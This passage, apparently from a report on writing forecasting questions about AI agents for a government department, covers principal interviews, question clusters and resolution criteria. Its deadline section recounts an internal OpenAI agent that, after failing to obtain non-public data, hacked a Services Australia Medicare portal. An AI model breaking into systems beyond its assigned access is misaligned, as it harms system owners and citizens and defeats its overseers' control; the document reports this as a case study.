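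The comparison with survey interviews is limited because a survey's sponsor has a written definition to recover, while the department has none for "riskier". The official definition of a job, for example, specifies that babysitting for three families counts as one job. When an official first hears the example of the false invoice, she may be making up her mind on the spot, so an experimenter couldn't measure how much of her meaning the interview recovered. Schober and colleagues limit their conclusions to facts and behaviour for a related reason. In an opinion survey, the "true value" may not exist until somebody asks, and explaining the terms might bias the answer.

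A forecaster can bias a principal in the same way. If he opens with "You mean things like confirmed break-ins?", a busy official will probably say yes, and she will have approved his idea without explaining her own. It is safer to ask for her examples first and then offer cases that suggest different meanings. He should also note which answers she gave firmly and which she seemed to make up on the spot.

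### Do language models ask?

When an AI system turns the request into a question, it takes over the forecaster's job of noticing what is missing. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no year. When the researchers asked whether each question was ambiguous, most of the models recognized a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60–80%, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When the researchers simply posed the questions, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Models asked even less often when given background passages. These were older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the task encouraged them to answer. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) reports that people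 in a dialogue task also seldom asked directly about ambiguous references, while language models sometimes did.

More recent experiments cover agents that spend many steps on a request before the user sees any result. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, first studied what real users leave out. They collected queries from three junior researchers who reworded their questions to a research agent until they were satisfied. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version added something missing from the first. The first version most often lacked scope, such as a period or population (45%), followed by precise terms (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%). Scope is also the kind of ambiguity that Su and Cardie's models named far less often than people did.

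Wen and colleagues then removed such details from benchmark questions and gave both versions to three agents. An AI judge scored every answer against the full question. On one benchmark, Tongyi DeepResearch's average score fell from 0.84 to 0.33, and it asked for clarification in about 1% of those runs. GPT-5.4 asked the most, in 13–18% of runs on the most heavily stripped questions. One question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsils, another agent wrote largely about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved.

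For the two agents that cite sources, the share of citations that supported their claims did not fall significantly, so checking the citations would not have revealed that the answer had moved away from what the user wanted. This is the same specification error that occurs in forecasting, but in a research report. An agent that states its assumptions is not necessarily safer. In three of four comparisons, runs with a stated assumption lost more quality than runs in which the agent noticed no gap in the request, possibly because agents notice only the largest gaps.

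The newest models still have the problem. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 computer tasks. Another model played the user, rephrasing each task as a retired person or a hurried manager might, and would answer up to five questions. Average completion fell from 69% with the original instructions to 44% with the rephrased ones. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had left out. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not recover the loss. Much of the loss had another cause, since in 60% of the cases that lost points the agent had acted on what the user said and still got something wrong.

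Missing restrictions are especially easy to overlook. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work) on 48 tasks with different pieces of information removed. Agents often failed to finish when the instructions lacked a goal. When the instructions left out the rules on what not to touch, agents finished 77.5% of the time, about as often as with full instructions, but no run both finished the task and obeyed the missing rules. Agents seldom asked about restrictions, perhaps because they could finish without knowing them. The department's request has the same weakness if it is meant to exclude attacks by outsiders but doesn't say so, because nothing would stop a system from writing a good question about such attacks.

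Training can make models ask more. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models they only prompted to clarify either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. They instead reward a model for a question when the user's reply makes the known right answer more likely. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a trained agent that asks for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decides whether to ask in 84% of all cases, including clear ones. These results are encouraging, but Li, Wu and Meng's method needs a known right answer, which a principal who has not made up her mind cannot supply.

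Asking more questions does not always help. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of programming tasks, warns that unnecessary questions waste the user's effort and fill the model's context with irrelevant material. In the tests of *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked the most questions, and on one set of programming tasks it gained 22 percentage points by asking, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing. On a different set, Gemini 3 Pro asked in only 18% of attempts but gained more per question than any other model did on any of the tests.

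In some systems, the model has nobody to ask what a question means. The rewriting prompt that Bosse and colleagues use opens as if a person were speaking: "I have a forecasting question that I'm interested in." But the agent rewrites the question without asking that person anything. A developer who adapts the prompt for use with real people would need to add an interview.

### An interview for the department

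Four questions would cover most of what the department's request leaves open. The interviewer, human or AI, should ask them before showing the official any draft, so that the official's answers don't come from the draft. The replies below are invented.

| Question | The official's reply |
|---|---|
| What will you decide with the help of this forecast? | Whether to renew the contract for the agents that pay our invoices and update our records |
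| What would have to happen for you to decide differently? | One leak of citizens' data, or errors that cost more than the agents save |
| When do you need the forecast, and what period should it cover? | By the end of July 2027; the new contract would run from October 2027 to September 2029 |
| Would these cases count? | See below |

The first reply narrows "AI agents" to the ones the department uses. The second replaces "riskier" with two outcomes and removes the need for a trend, because one leak would be enough even if leaks were becoming rarer. The third separates the day a principal needs the forecast from the period in which the harm would matter, which she may easily confuse.

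For the fourth question, the interviewer describes a few cases and asks the official whether each one counts. If a clerk approves a false invoice that an agent drafted, the official says it counts, because the clerk has 400 invoices a day and the department bought the agents so that he could stop reading invoices closely. If a gang uses its own agent to break into another ministry, the official says it doesn't count, because that is a matter for the security budget. If an agent deletes a thousand records and a technician restores them within the hour, the official hesitates, and the interviewer should write "undecided" instead of pressing for an answer. The interviewer should also include an odd case that will probably never arise, such as an agent that overpays a supplier who returns the money, because the survey experiments suggest that an irrelevant detail can prompt people to question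 their own definitions.

Finally, the interviewer reads the answers back and asks what is missing. Given these answers, the forecasters' original question about confirmed intrusions would be nearly useless to the department. A break-in by an outsider could resolve the question Yes without affecting the decision, and the question closes in June 2027, three months before the new contract would begin.

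## Breaking a broad request into several questions

The official in the interview said she would drop the AI agents that pay her department's invoices and update its records after one leak of citizens' data, or if their errors cost more than the agents save. If forecasters joined these two conditions with "or" in a single question, she could not tell from a forecast of 30% whether to spend money on data security or on checking invoices.

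Most requests from governments are broader than hers. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) point out in *A Better Crystal Ball* that the probability of a single event is also a poor guide to its importance. For example, a forecast of whether Vladimir Putin will give up power within two years doesn't cover what his departure would mean for relations with the US. Practitioners therefore write a set of questions and read the answers together.

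### From scenario to metric

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, tried this on Foretell, its public crowd-forecasting platform. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) starts from scenarios for 2025. In one, "Domestic & Securitized", US-China tensions have risen, the economy has become weaker and less global, and American AI companies depend more on defence money.

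Nobody can look up whether the scenario has happened, so it is broken into predictors, the nearer trends that would lead to it. The five predictors are rising tensions with China, rising defence spending on AI research, falling commercial spending on it, less migration of skilled workers, and no growth in remote tech work. Most predictors are still too vague to forecast, so each gets one or more metrics. For tensions, the metrics are US trade with China, visas for highly accomplished Chinese workers, American opinion of China, and Chinese military flights into Japanese airspace.

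The crowd forecasts each metric, and the researchers compare its forecast with a projection from past data:

trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection) / size of the projection's confidence interval

The crowd expected trade of $505 billion in 2021, which was $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the interval of $156 billion gives a departure of about 0.9 in the direction of higher tensions. The other three metrics scored 1.1, 0.5 and 0, so the average for tensions was 0.6. This method keeps the comparison with the past that was lost in the department's first question about intrusions.

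Foretell's early record covers only the forecasts of individual metrics, at the lowest level of this breakdown. CSET's *crowd performance analysis* covers the first 16 metric questions to resolve and suggests that the crowd may be good at spotting departures from trend. That skill is useful, but a crowd could forecast trade perfectly even if trade were a poor guide to tensions.

### Components from interviews

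In the 2020 report, the researchers chose the components themselves. For *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (Page, 2021), CSET instead interviewed 17 stakeholders from the Defense Department, industry and academia about the question "What is the future of the relationship between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley?" Interviewers asked them what would count as a better or worse relationship. They also asked them to imagine that in five years the relationship had turned out better or worse than they expected, and to give the most likely reasons.

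The interviews produced two measures of the relationship (contracts, and the department's access to tech workers) and six factors that might change it, such as Chinese military aggression and protests by tech employees. Page then chose 19 metrics to represent them. Ten of the 17 people expected the relationship to improve. The group also forecast the metrics, so Page could look for those on which the two camps differed and see which camp the crowd supported.

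The camps differed most clearly on the value of the department's contracts with five big tech companies. The optimists expected $1.9 billion a year by mid-2024, while the others and the crowd expected $1.4 billion. There were also statistically significant differences on big tech's revenue and on public confidence in the military. But the camps were small, and with 19 metrics, about one such difference would turn up by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so these results are mainly useful as a starting point for discussion.

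Forecasts could not settle another disagreement, over whether a stronger American tech sector would improve the relationship, as four people thought, or make it worse, as five did. A forecast of higher tech revenue is good news to the first group and bad news to the second, so Page sensibly declined to say what the forecasts on this factor meant for the relationship. Without the survey, a team could easily have treated them all as good for it.

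Interviews also don't guarantee good metrics. One metric for access to tech workers was the share of Carnegie Mellon computer science graduates whose first employer has a contract with the Defense Department. A graduate who improves Amazon's shopping recommendations counts toward that share because Amazon has such a contract. People's forecasts of this metric correlated only weakly (0.2) with their expectations for the relationship.

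### RAND's method and its successor

Foretell moved to the University of Maryland and then to RAND, a policy research organisation, where it became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes a similar chain with different names. A strategic issue has drivers, drivers may have sub-drivers, and each of these has signals, which are events or metrics that forecasters can predict. Managers, analysts and subject experts then combine the forecasts into a dashboard, report or index, a step called "recomposition".

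Recomposition is the hardest part to check. The programme has closed, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive records forecasters' accuracy and the outcomes of 298 scored questions, but not whether the recomposed view of any strategic issue proved right.

*Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (2026), a paper from RAND and Metaculus, describes a fuller procedure in five steps. A team first agrees on the issue, the period and the stakeholders. It then develops scenarios, breaks them into drivers and signals, and turns the signals into questions, keeping those with a high value of information (how much the decision-maker would learn from an answer). Next it arranges the questions on a map. As forecasts change, the team uses the probabilities and the forecasters' reasons to update the scenarios, and it reconsiders them when a result contradicts an important assumption. Finally it briefs policymakers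 and repeats the process on a schedule that matches their planning cycle.

AI can do much of the drafting. Metaculus's Radiant, for example, generated a map of how AI might develop now that companies offer agents as desktop software. AI bots can also supply forecasts, and *Introducing Radiant, a networked forecasting tool for strategic decision-makers* describes their accuracy as approaching that of Metaculus's crowd. People still decide what the issue is, whom to consult and whether a surprising result should change the scenarios. They also need to decide what is missing from the map, which may be harder when it appears within minutes and looks finished.

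### Clusters of indicators

These methods all draw on Tetlock's idea of question clusters. Scoblic and Tetlock illustrate it with a scenario in which China dominates the world by 2050. They ask whether China will control the island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, whether its economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state television will overtake Voice of America among African viewers. No single answer should change anyone's mind about 2050, but if all three forecasts moved the same way, the US might want to reconsider its strategy.

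The questions are deliberately unlike each other. Karger and colleagues want indicators that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but weakly with one another, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose each of k indicators has a correlation of r with the outcome and ρ with each of the others. If the indicators are on a common scale, the correlation between their average and the outcome is

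R = r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Suppose four indicators each have a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome. If they are near-duplicates, with a correlation of 0.8 between each pair, their average has a correlation of only 0.43 with the outcome, hardly better than one indicator alone. If they are fairly independent, with a correlation of 0.2 between each pair, that figure rises to 0.63. Questions about break-ins at four ministries would be near-duplicates, so the department would learn little more from all four than from one.

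Nobody has the data to calculate r for an outcome decades away, though. Karger and colleagues say that the simplest clusters rest on informed observers' hunches, with no objective way to ensure that the observers choose well. They propose conditional trees, in which forecasters state how each early event would change the probability of the final one, but these estimates are also judgments.

### Reciprocal scoring

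Tetlock's answer to the trade-off between rigor and relevance combines clusters with a way to score forecasters on the large question itself, without waiting for the outcome. In this method, called reciprocal scoring, the organiser randomly divides proven forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the median of the other team's judgments. Suppose the question is whether AI will have severely disrupted white-collar work by 2040. If Team A predicts that Team B's median will be 20% and it turns out to be 26%, Team A can learn the next day that its squared error is (0.20 − 0.26)² = 0.0036.

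Two teams that answered 50% to every question would match perfectly and learn nothing. The method needs rules that make such shortcuts impractical, and forecasters who expect the other team to take the question seriously. A team with that expectation can best predict the other's answer by working carefully itself. *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains this in terms of a Schelling point, an answer on which people converge without communicating. If everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose.

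*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies of the method. In the first, the researchers randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, to an ordinary scoring rule that used real outcomes, or to a control group. The first two groups were equally accurate, and both beat the control group. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) adds that this study had 1,284 participants and ten forecasting tasks. Participants under reciprocal scoring spent as long on their answers and consulted as many sources as those scored on real outcomes.

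These are good results, but the task was somewhat different. The participants, recruited online, were predicting the answers of a separate panel of superforecasters, which were already likely to be accurate. In the second study, two expert teams did predict each other's estimates of how many deaths various COVID-19 policies would prevent. Nobody can observe what would have happened under policies that governments did not adopt, so that study could show whether the teams agreed but not whether they were right.

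The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards agreement. The review classifies it as "Output Agreement in groups", meaning that people earn more when their answers match. Karger and colleagues accept that two teams can agree because they share a misconception. They call the method a silver standard, and they would ask forecasters to predict both the outcome and the other team's forecast whenever the outcome will eventually be known. That would show how closely accuracy about the other team tracks accuracy about the outcome, at least for events that resolve within a few years.

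Agreement between the teams also doesn't protect against specification error. If the department gave both teams its original request and both wrongly took "riskier" to mean "more break-ins", they could still predict each other's answers almost perfectly and earn excellent scores.

### Concerns that are not on the list

A set of questions can omit something important even when it is based on interviews with the right people. Several of Page's interviewees named AI regulation, the Defense Department's culture, or the obstacles facing companies new to defence work as critical to the relationship, but none of these became a component because they were too hard to measure. Page acknowledges this and recommends using scenario planning alongside the forecasts.

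In that case the interviewees had at least mentioned the missing concerns. People choosing from someone else's list may never mention concerns it leaves out. After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which one issue had mattered most to their vote. Some answered in their own words, while others heard five options but could still volunteer another. Pew's *Writing Survey Questions* gives the results.

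| | In their own words | With five options |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the economy | 35% | 58% |
| Gave an answer not among the five options | 43% | 8% |

When voters were given a list, about four-fifths of the answers outside it disappeared, although voters were still free to give them. The closed results showed no sign of this loss, since nearly everyone had picked an option. An official who agrees that a forecaster's five components are the main ones may likewise be leaving out concerns they would have raised without a list.

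Open questions miss things too. *What Issues Are Most Important To Voters in This Election?*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, statistically tied for second place when voters judged a list of issues. Only 3% named it when asked to give the most important issue in their own words. Part of the gap arises because voters could call many listed issues important but could name only one. Some voters probably meant Medicare when they said "health care". People also skip open questions more often than closed ones, according to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*.

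Pew usually addresses this by running a pilot with an open question and building the list from the most common answers. People who have just answered closed questions on a topic tend to repeat ideas from those questions when an open question follows, which is another reason to interview the official before showing her a list.

Repass complains in *Measuring Issues* that pollsters take their options from whatever candidates and the media are discussing, which may not be what worries voters. An AI system that draws its components from news articles would have the same bias. Repass also estimates that on most issues at least half of respondents guess to avoid looking uninformed. An official who rates twenty suggested risks in five minutes is probably guessing on some of them too.

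### Weights and interactions

Once the components are chosen, someone has to decide how much weight each one gets. Page and colleagues took a simple average of their four metrics for US–China tensions, which gave 0.6. They point out that putting half the weight on trade, a tenth on flights into Japanese airspace and a fifth on each of the others gives 0.8. Equal weighting is also a judgment, because it treats a collapse in trade as no more important than a change in visa numbers.

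The choice would have mattered much more if the five predictors had been combined into one score for the scenario. Three of them were moving towards "Domestic & Securitized", by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and commercial spending on AI was moving away from it by 0.2. Remote work was moving away by 5.2, based on a single metric, job advertisements for remote software engineers. A simple average of all five would have been about −0.9, firmly against the scenario. Without remote work, it would have been about +0.2. Page and colleagues wisely did not calculate a total, reasoning that it would magnify errors in how the components were chosen and weighted.

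Asking the principal for weights is better than leaving them unstated, but the wording can change the answer. A vivid component can receive more weight than the whole category that contains it. In January 2002, Pew asked Americans whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 34% chose foreign policy. When Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", which was one part of foreign policy, 52% chose it.

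Agreement is a poor test as well. *Bit by Bit*'s section on *Measurement* describes an experiment by the survey researchers Schuman and Presser, who asked some people whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions, and asked others whether they agreed with the reverse. About 60% of each group agreed. If a forecaster asks the official whether she agrees that leaks matter more than wrong payments, her "yes" may not mean much, so he should ask her which matters more.

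Sometimes no weighted average of the forecasts will work. The official said that one leak would be enough to end the contract, so she needs a rule that joins the questions with "or". Averaging a worrying forecast of a leak with four reassuring forecasts would hide the one she cares about. Even with an "or" rule, the separate forecasts don't fully determine the combined one. If the chance of a leak is 10% and the chance of excessive costs is 20%, the chance of at least one is anywhere from 20% to 30%, depending on how likely the two are to happen together.

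Components can also affect each other. A wrong invoice costs the department money only if an agent drafts it and a clerk approves it. Suppose 2% of the agents' invoices are wrong and clerks miss 10% of those, so the department wrongly pays 0.2% of invoices. The agents then improve until only 1% are wrong, but the clerks, who now trust them, miss 40% of the errors. The department now wrongly pays 0.4% of invoices. A forecast that the agents' error rate would fall would have been correct, even though the department's losses doubled.

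### Five questions for the department

The following set covers most of what the official asked for. The wording is still loose, and each question would need full resolution criteria.

| Concern | Question | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A data leak | Will the department report a leak of citizens' data caused by one of its agents between October 2027 and September 2029? | How many people it affects, and leaks that nobody notices |
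| Costly errors | Will auditors find that the agents' errors cost more than the agents saved in the contract's first year? | Costs to citizens, such as a late benefit payment |
| A worsening trend | Will a larger share of the agents' invoices be wrong in June 2027 than in June 2026? | Whether the errors are large or small |
| Weaker checking | Will clerks miss more than a quarter of the false invoices that auditors plant in June 2027? | Real errors that are harder to spot than planted ones |
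| Hidden errors | What share of the agents' wrong payments will nobody have discovered by September 2029? | Any check against the truth |

The third and fourth questions can resolve before the official needs her forecast at the end of July 2027, so she would have two answers as well as three forecasts. They belong together because agents and clerks interact. Nobody can ever settle the fifth question, so it suits reciprocal scoring, and she should treat the result as the opinion of careful people.

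The set of questions still has no forecast of what would happen without the agents. Clerks also leak data and pay false invoices, so a 10% chance of a leak could favor renewing the contract if the chance without the agents were 15%. The set also leaves out deleted records that a technician quickly restores, because the official had not decided whether they count.

The five questions also don't cover what would happen if the department later wanted to stop using the agents, because nobody asked about that in the interview. By September 2029, the staff who know how to process invoices by hand may have retired. This matters because the department originally asked about the risk of relying on agents.

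## Writing the resolution criteria and what each choice leaves out

One of the department's five questions was whether it would report a leak of citizens' data caused by one of its agents between October 2027 and September 2029. Forecasters can't work on that yet, because it's unclear whether a letter sent to the wrong address is a leak, or whether the agent caused the leak if a clerk pressed "send". Somebody has to write resolution criteria by choosing an event, a threshold, a deadline, a source, and a fallback rule in case the source doesn't settle the question. Each choice leaves out something the official may have wanted to know.

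### The event and the threshold

*Best practices for question writing*, part of the AI Forecasting Dictionary, lists common ways for a precise question to miss its author's purpose. One is spurious resolution, in which an event fits the wording but isn't what the author had in mind. An example, adapted from a real Good Judgment Project question, is whether an incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone by 2018. Several countries claim parts of that sea, so the author was presumably worried about fighting. But the question would also have resolved Yes if a battleship had accidentally run over a fishing boat.

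That definition covers deaths but not their cause. A writer can add the cause, as Manheim does in *Systematizing Epistemics* with a version that requires a fatality "in a confrontation between different countries". Someone then has to decide whether a collision was an accident, and the governments involved may give opposite accounts. Writers are tempted to leave causes out because a death is much easier to verify than its cause.

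A trivial pathway is harder to notice, because the event is the right one but its timing depends on something uninteresting. The dictionary's example is a question about when an AI system will play the video game Angry Birds better than humans without hard-coded knowledge. The question's writer would want to learn how quickly AI is overcoming the game's difficulties, such as simulating physics. But few people seemed interested in the yearly competition, and performance had even been declining, so the answer depended on whether anyone with enough money and skill would bother. The department's leak question has the same weakness. If the department moved its citizens' records to a system the agents couldn't reach, the forecast would fall even if the agents hadn't improved.

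A badly set threshold can also waste a question. The date when AI can do 100% of jobs may be very different from the date when it can do 99.999% of them, because a few odd jobs ("underwater basket weaving") could remain unautomated for uninteresting reasons. And nobody learns anything from a forecast of whether the world will invest less than $100 trillion in AI research in a year, because that is roughly the size of the whole world economy. The dictionary advises choosing the value that makes the answer most uncertain, but the official's decision may depend on a different value, as with the limit of 50 intrusions a year.

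Any single threshold leaves out how severe a leak is. Suppose the criteria count only leaks that expose at least 100 people, and forecasters give two rival agents the same 10% chance of one. One agent's leaks would typically expose a few hundred people and the other's about a million, but the official would see identical forecasts. If she also asked about leaks that expose at least 10,000 and at least a million people, the forecasts for the three thresholds might be 10%, 1% and 0.1% for one agent and 10%, 9% and 5% for the other. The criteria also leave out near misses. A leak that exposes 99 people counts the same as no leak, as does one that a technician stops a minute before it would have happened.

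### The deadline

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it hacked into a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

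| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident, after a review of billions of agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public tip-off address at Services Australia, where nobody notices the message that day | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox | 84 |
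| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 24 September | The prime minister makes the breach public | 97 |

The department originally asked whether a national government would publicly confirm such an intrusion in the first half of 2027. If the question had covered January to June 2026 instead, this breach would not have resolved it Yes, because the government didn't know about it yet. The same question about July to December 2026 would have resolved Yes. Someone comparing the two half-years could conclude that agents became dangerous after June, although this one broke in on 19 June.

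A writer can avoid this by setting one date for the event and a later one for reports of it. Manheim recommends specifying both the period a forecast covers and when it resolves. A question about breaches by 30 June, with reports accepted until 31 December, would have counted this one, but forecasters would have had to wait six months for the score. It would still count only breaches that somebody finds. OpenAI found this one by going back through old runs, and a company that never looked would have nothing to report.

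The deadline also needs a time zone. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) appeared at 7.14 am on 24 September in Canberra, when it was still 23 September in London.

Even with better dates, the original question would have told the department little about this breach. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed non-public files, but the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the government did not believe it had reached any personal information. A Yes would not have conveyed these details or recorded the failed attempt on the health institute. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for unauthorised access to government "websites", but a yes-or-no question can't distinguish access to several sites from access to one. The official in the interview would not have counted the breach at all,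 because the agent belonged to an outsider.

### The source and the fallback rule

If a question requires public confirmation, the breach has to happen and somebody has to confirm it in time. Ignoring false confirmations,

P(Yes) = P(breach) × P(confirmation in time, given a breach)

If there is a 40% chance of a breach and a 25% chance that a government would confirm it in time, the forecast should be 10%. If a new disclosure law raised the chance of confirmation to 75%, the forecast would rise to 30% even though the agents were no more dangerous.

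In 2006, the online exchange Tradesports offered a contract that would pay $100 if North Korea launched a test missile that left its airspace by 31 July. North Korea fired several on 4 July. But *A Predictions Markets Mess* (Fortnow, 2006) explains that the fine print required the US Department of Defense to verify that the missiles had left North Korean airspace. Tradesports couldn't get that verification, so it settled the contract at $0.

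The department had nearly given the required confirmation. According to a reader's letter in National Review, it had acknowledged the launches and said that all the missiles landed in the Sea of Japan, but had not explicitly said that any of them left North Korean airspace. When the reader wrote, the contract had last traded at 33.5, which implied roughly a one-in-three chance that a launch everyone knew about would count. Fortnow concludes that such a market predicts whether the department will acknowledge a launch, rather than whether one occurs.

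Peter (2006), in *Tradesports Claim Definition*, argues that disputes may be inevitable on such ambitious subjects but that this confusion was avoidable. Tradesports could have stated whether the contract was about the department's confirmation or about the missiles, with the department's statements used only to resolve doubts. Metaculus has since adopted the default that a question is about the "true answer" unless the author stresses otherwise, and its checklist for moderators calls for fallback sources. The checklist also discourages questions that depend on somebody saying particular words, because public figures under pressure choose vague ones. The department's original question, which used the words "publicly confirm", goes against that advice.

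If the named source doesn't settle the question, a fallback rule can send the resolver to another source, annul the question or give a default answer. A contract listed in Polymarket Explorer's *Another US strike on Venezuela by...?* defaults to No. Polymarket, a large prediction market, keeps the contract open for two days after the deadline. If credible reporting can't confirm the date and time of a strike by then, the contract resolves No, even if confirmation comes later. Traders get their money quickly, but a No can mean either that nothing happened or that nobody could confirm a strike in time. Under the same rule, a question about the Medicare breach would have resolved No about three months before the public heard of the breach.

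Annulling a question is more honest for a principal, but forecasters who researched it get no score. Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a partial remedy from Augur, another prediction market, where traders can buy a contract that pays out if the exchange invalidates the question. A high price for that contract is a public warning that the wording is faulty.

### What the principal does next

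The leak question also leaves out the decision it is meant to inform. If the official drops the agents before October 2027, they can't leak anything afterwards, and the question resolves No. A forecast of 10% could therefore mean that forecasters are sure she will renew the contract and see a 10% chance of a leak, or that they see a 20% chance of a leak if she renews and a 50% chance that she will. She needs to know which, because she is deciding whether to renew. And if forecasters say 60% and she cancels the contract in response, they get a poor Brier score of 0.36 even though their forecast helped her decide.

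The writer can begin the question with "If the department renews the contract" and annul it if the department doesn't. That protects the forecasters' scores, but if she heeds a warning and the contract isn't renewed, nobody will find out whether the warning was right. The condition can also mislead her, because renewal may itself be a sign that the agents have been doing well. Forecasts about a legal pause on AI training misled the policymaker earlier in the same way.

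The department also controls whether it "reports" a leak, so it could produce a No by keeping quiet. Gil warns that forecasters with enough money at stake may change the world to meet the resolution criteria. A department with a reputation to protect has a similar motive, so the writer should choose a source the department doesn't control.

### Ambiguous and misaligned questions

Gil calls a question with a specification error "misaligned", and distinguishes it from one that is merely ambiguous.

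Gil's example of an ambiguous question is a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would, by the end of 2021, regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for less than $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant. One possible restaurant was a company's test kitchen, which initially gave the food away. An arbiter eventually settled the bet but was still not certain the decision was right. Gil's example of a misaligned question is the missile contract, where the rules were clear but the answer was about the wrong thing.

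More recent markets have also led to disputes over ordinary words. The law firm Steptoe describes a dispute over whether the rapper Cardi B "performed" at the Super Bowl when she appeared briefly in the background of the halftime show without a microphone. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that traders disagree about whether Polymarket's own US platform was "live" once a small group of testers could use it.

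Fixing ambiguity can make misalignment worse. A vague word usually has many clear cases and some borderline ones. To settle the borderline cases, the writer ties the word to something easy to check, such as an official statement, which then misclassifies some of the clear cases. If a writer defined "perform" as singing into a microphone, Cardi B's appearance would be easy to rule on, but a star who danced through the whole show would not count as having performed. Tradesports presumably named the Defense Department to prevent arguments about where a missile had gone, but ended up excluding missiles that the department itself had reported in the Sea of Japan. A commenter on Fortnow's post blamed the whole problem on naming a source in advance, and wanted a judge who could use any source. Gil also thinks some ambiguity can help when a good definition is hard to write, if a trusted arbiter can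 follow the spirit of the question.

Who loses from a misaligned question depends on whether forecasters notice the problem in advance. If they do, they forecast the wording, and the principal gets a forecast of something she didn't ask about. Otherwise, they forecast what she meant and lose when the question resolves the other way. Gil thinks the missile contract mostly hurt the traders, who had bet as though the department would confirm any launch. That seems right for prices before 4 July. But traders who have lost money on a technicality will read the fine print next time, so misaligned wording in later contracts is likely to hurt the principals.

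### Detailed rules or a judge

Manheim compares the choice to one in accounting, where American standards rely on detailed rules and international standards rely more on general principles that accountants apply to each case. Rules are useful when people don't trust whoever makes the decision, or when they need to predict it. For example, police can enforce a speed limit more easily than a ban on "unsafe" driving. But somebody has to keep updating the rules as people find loopholes. Manheim argues that forecasters usually want clear rules, while the people who read the forecasts want answers that match the question's intent.

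Manheim gives the example of H.R. 2280, a bill in the US Congress on "straw purchases" of firearms, in which one person buys a gun for another. A question about whether Democrats will pass that bill with 51 votes in the Senate is very well defined. But its answer could easily mislead, since Congress might fold the bill into another one or pass a moderate Republican's version, or the president might veto it. Manheim would rather ask whether Congress will pass and enact "a bill such as H.R. 2280". That wording is vaguer, but its borderline cases are closer to the ones a reader would care about, such as a bill that restricts only some straw purchases. Manheim admits it would be the worse question under Metaculus's current system.

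A critic in the comments doubts that resolving a question by its intent is worth the uncertainty. He says he became much less comfortable using Polymarket after it, in his opinion, changed the resolution criteria of a market on the US election. He also points out that people disagree about what is clear, since wording that seemed unambiguous to him and the question's author confused another forecaster. He thinks an adaptive approach works only in a small group of like-minded people.

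Another commenter on Fortnow's post describes a bookmaker that had too much freedom as a judge. The commenter had bet that Karl Rove, an adviser to President George W. Bush, would not resign or be fired by 15 November 2005. Rove was still in his job after that date, but the bookmaker refused to pay because he was "still under investigation", a condition that was not in the wager. It paid only after Rove's lawyer indicated that there would be no charges.

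| | Cost to forecasters | Cost to the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules | They can be right about the event and lose on a technicality | The answer may not match what she meant, and forecasts drift towards the fine print |
| A judge who applies a stated purpose | They have to predict the judge, who may be biased or have money at stake | Some forecasters stay away, and the forecast is partly about the judge |

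Manheim's reply to the critic is more cautious than the original post. It lets intent decide the answer when the wording is ambiguous, but not when it is clear. This is a sensible compromise, but the missile traders would have received nothing under it, because the fine print was clear. The original post would have favoured them. It recommends putting reality above reporting when the technical criteria fail for reasons unrelated to the question's intent, as when a source is discontinued. Metaculus's "true answer" default would also have favoured the traders. Metaculus's approach is better for a principal, as long as forecasters know about it before they start.

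### A suit and an invasion

Both approaches have problems when a question has no stated purpose. In February 2025, a reporter in the Oval Office asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, why he wasn't wearing a suit, and he replied that he would wear one after the war. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* therefore describes a bet on the suit as essentially a bet on peace. In April, a Yes share cost about 6 cents and could pay out a dollar.

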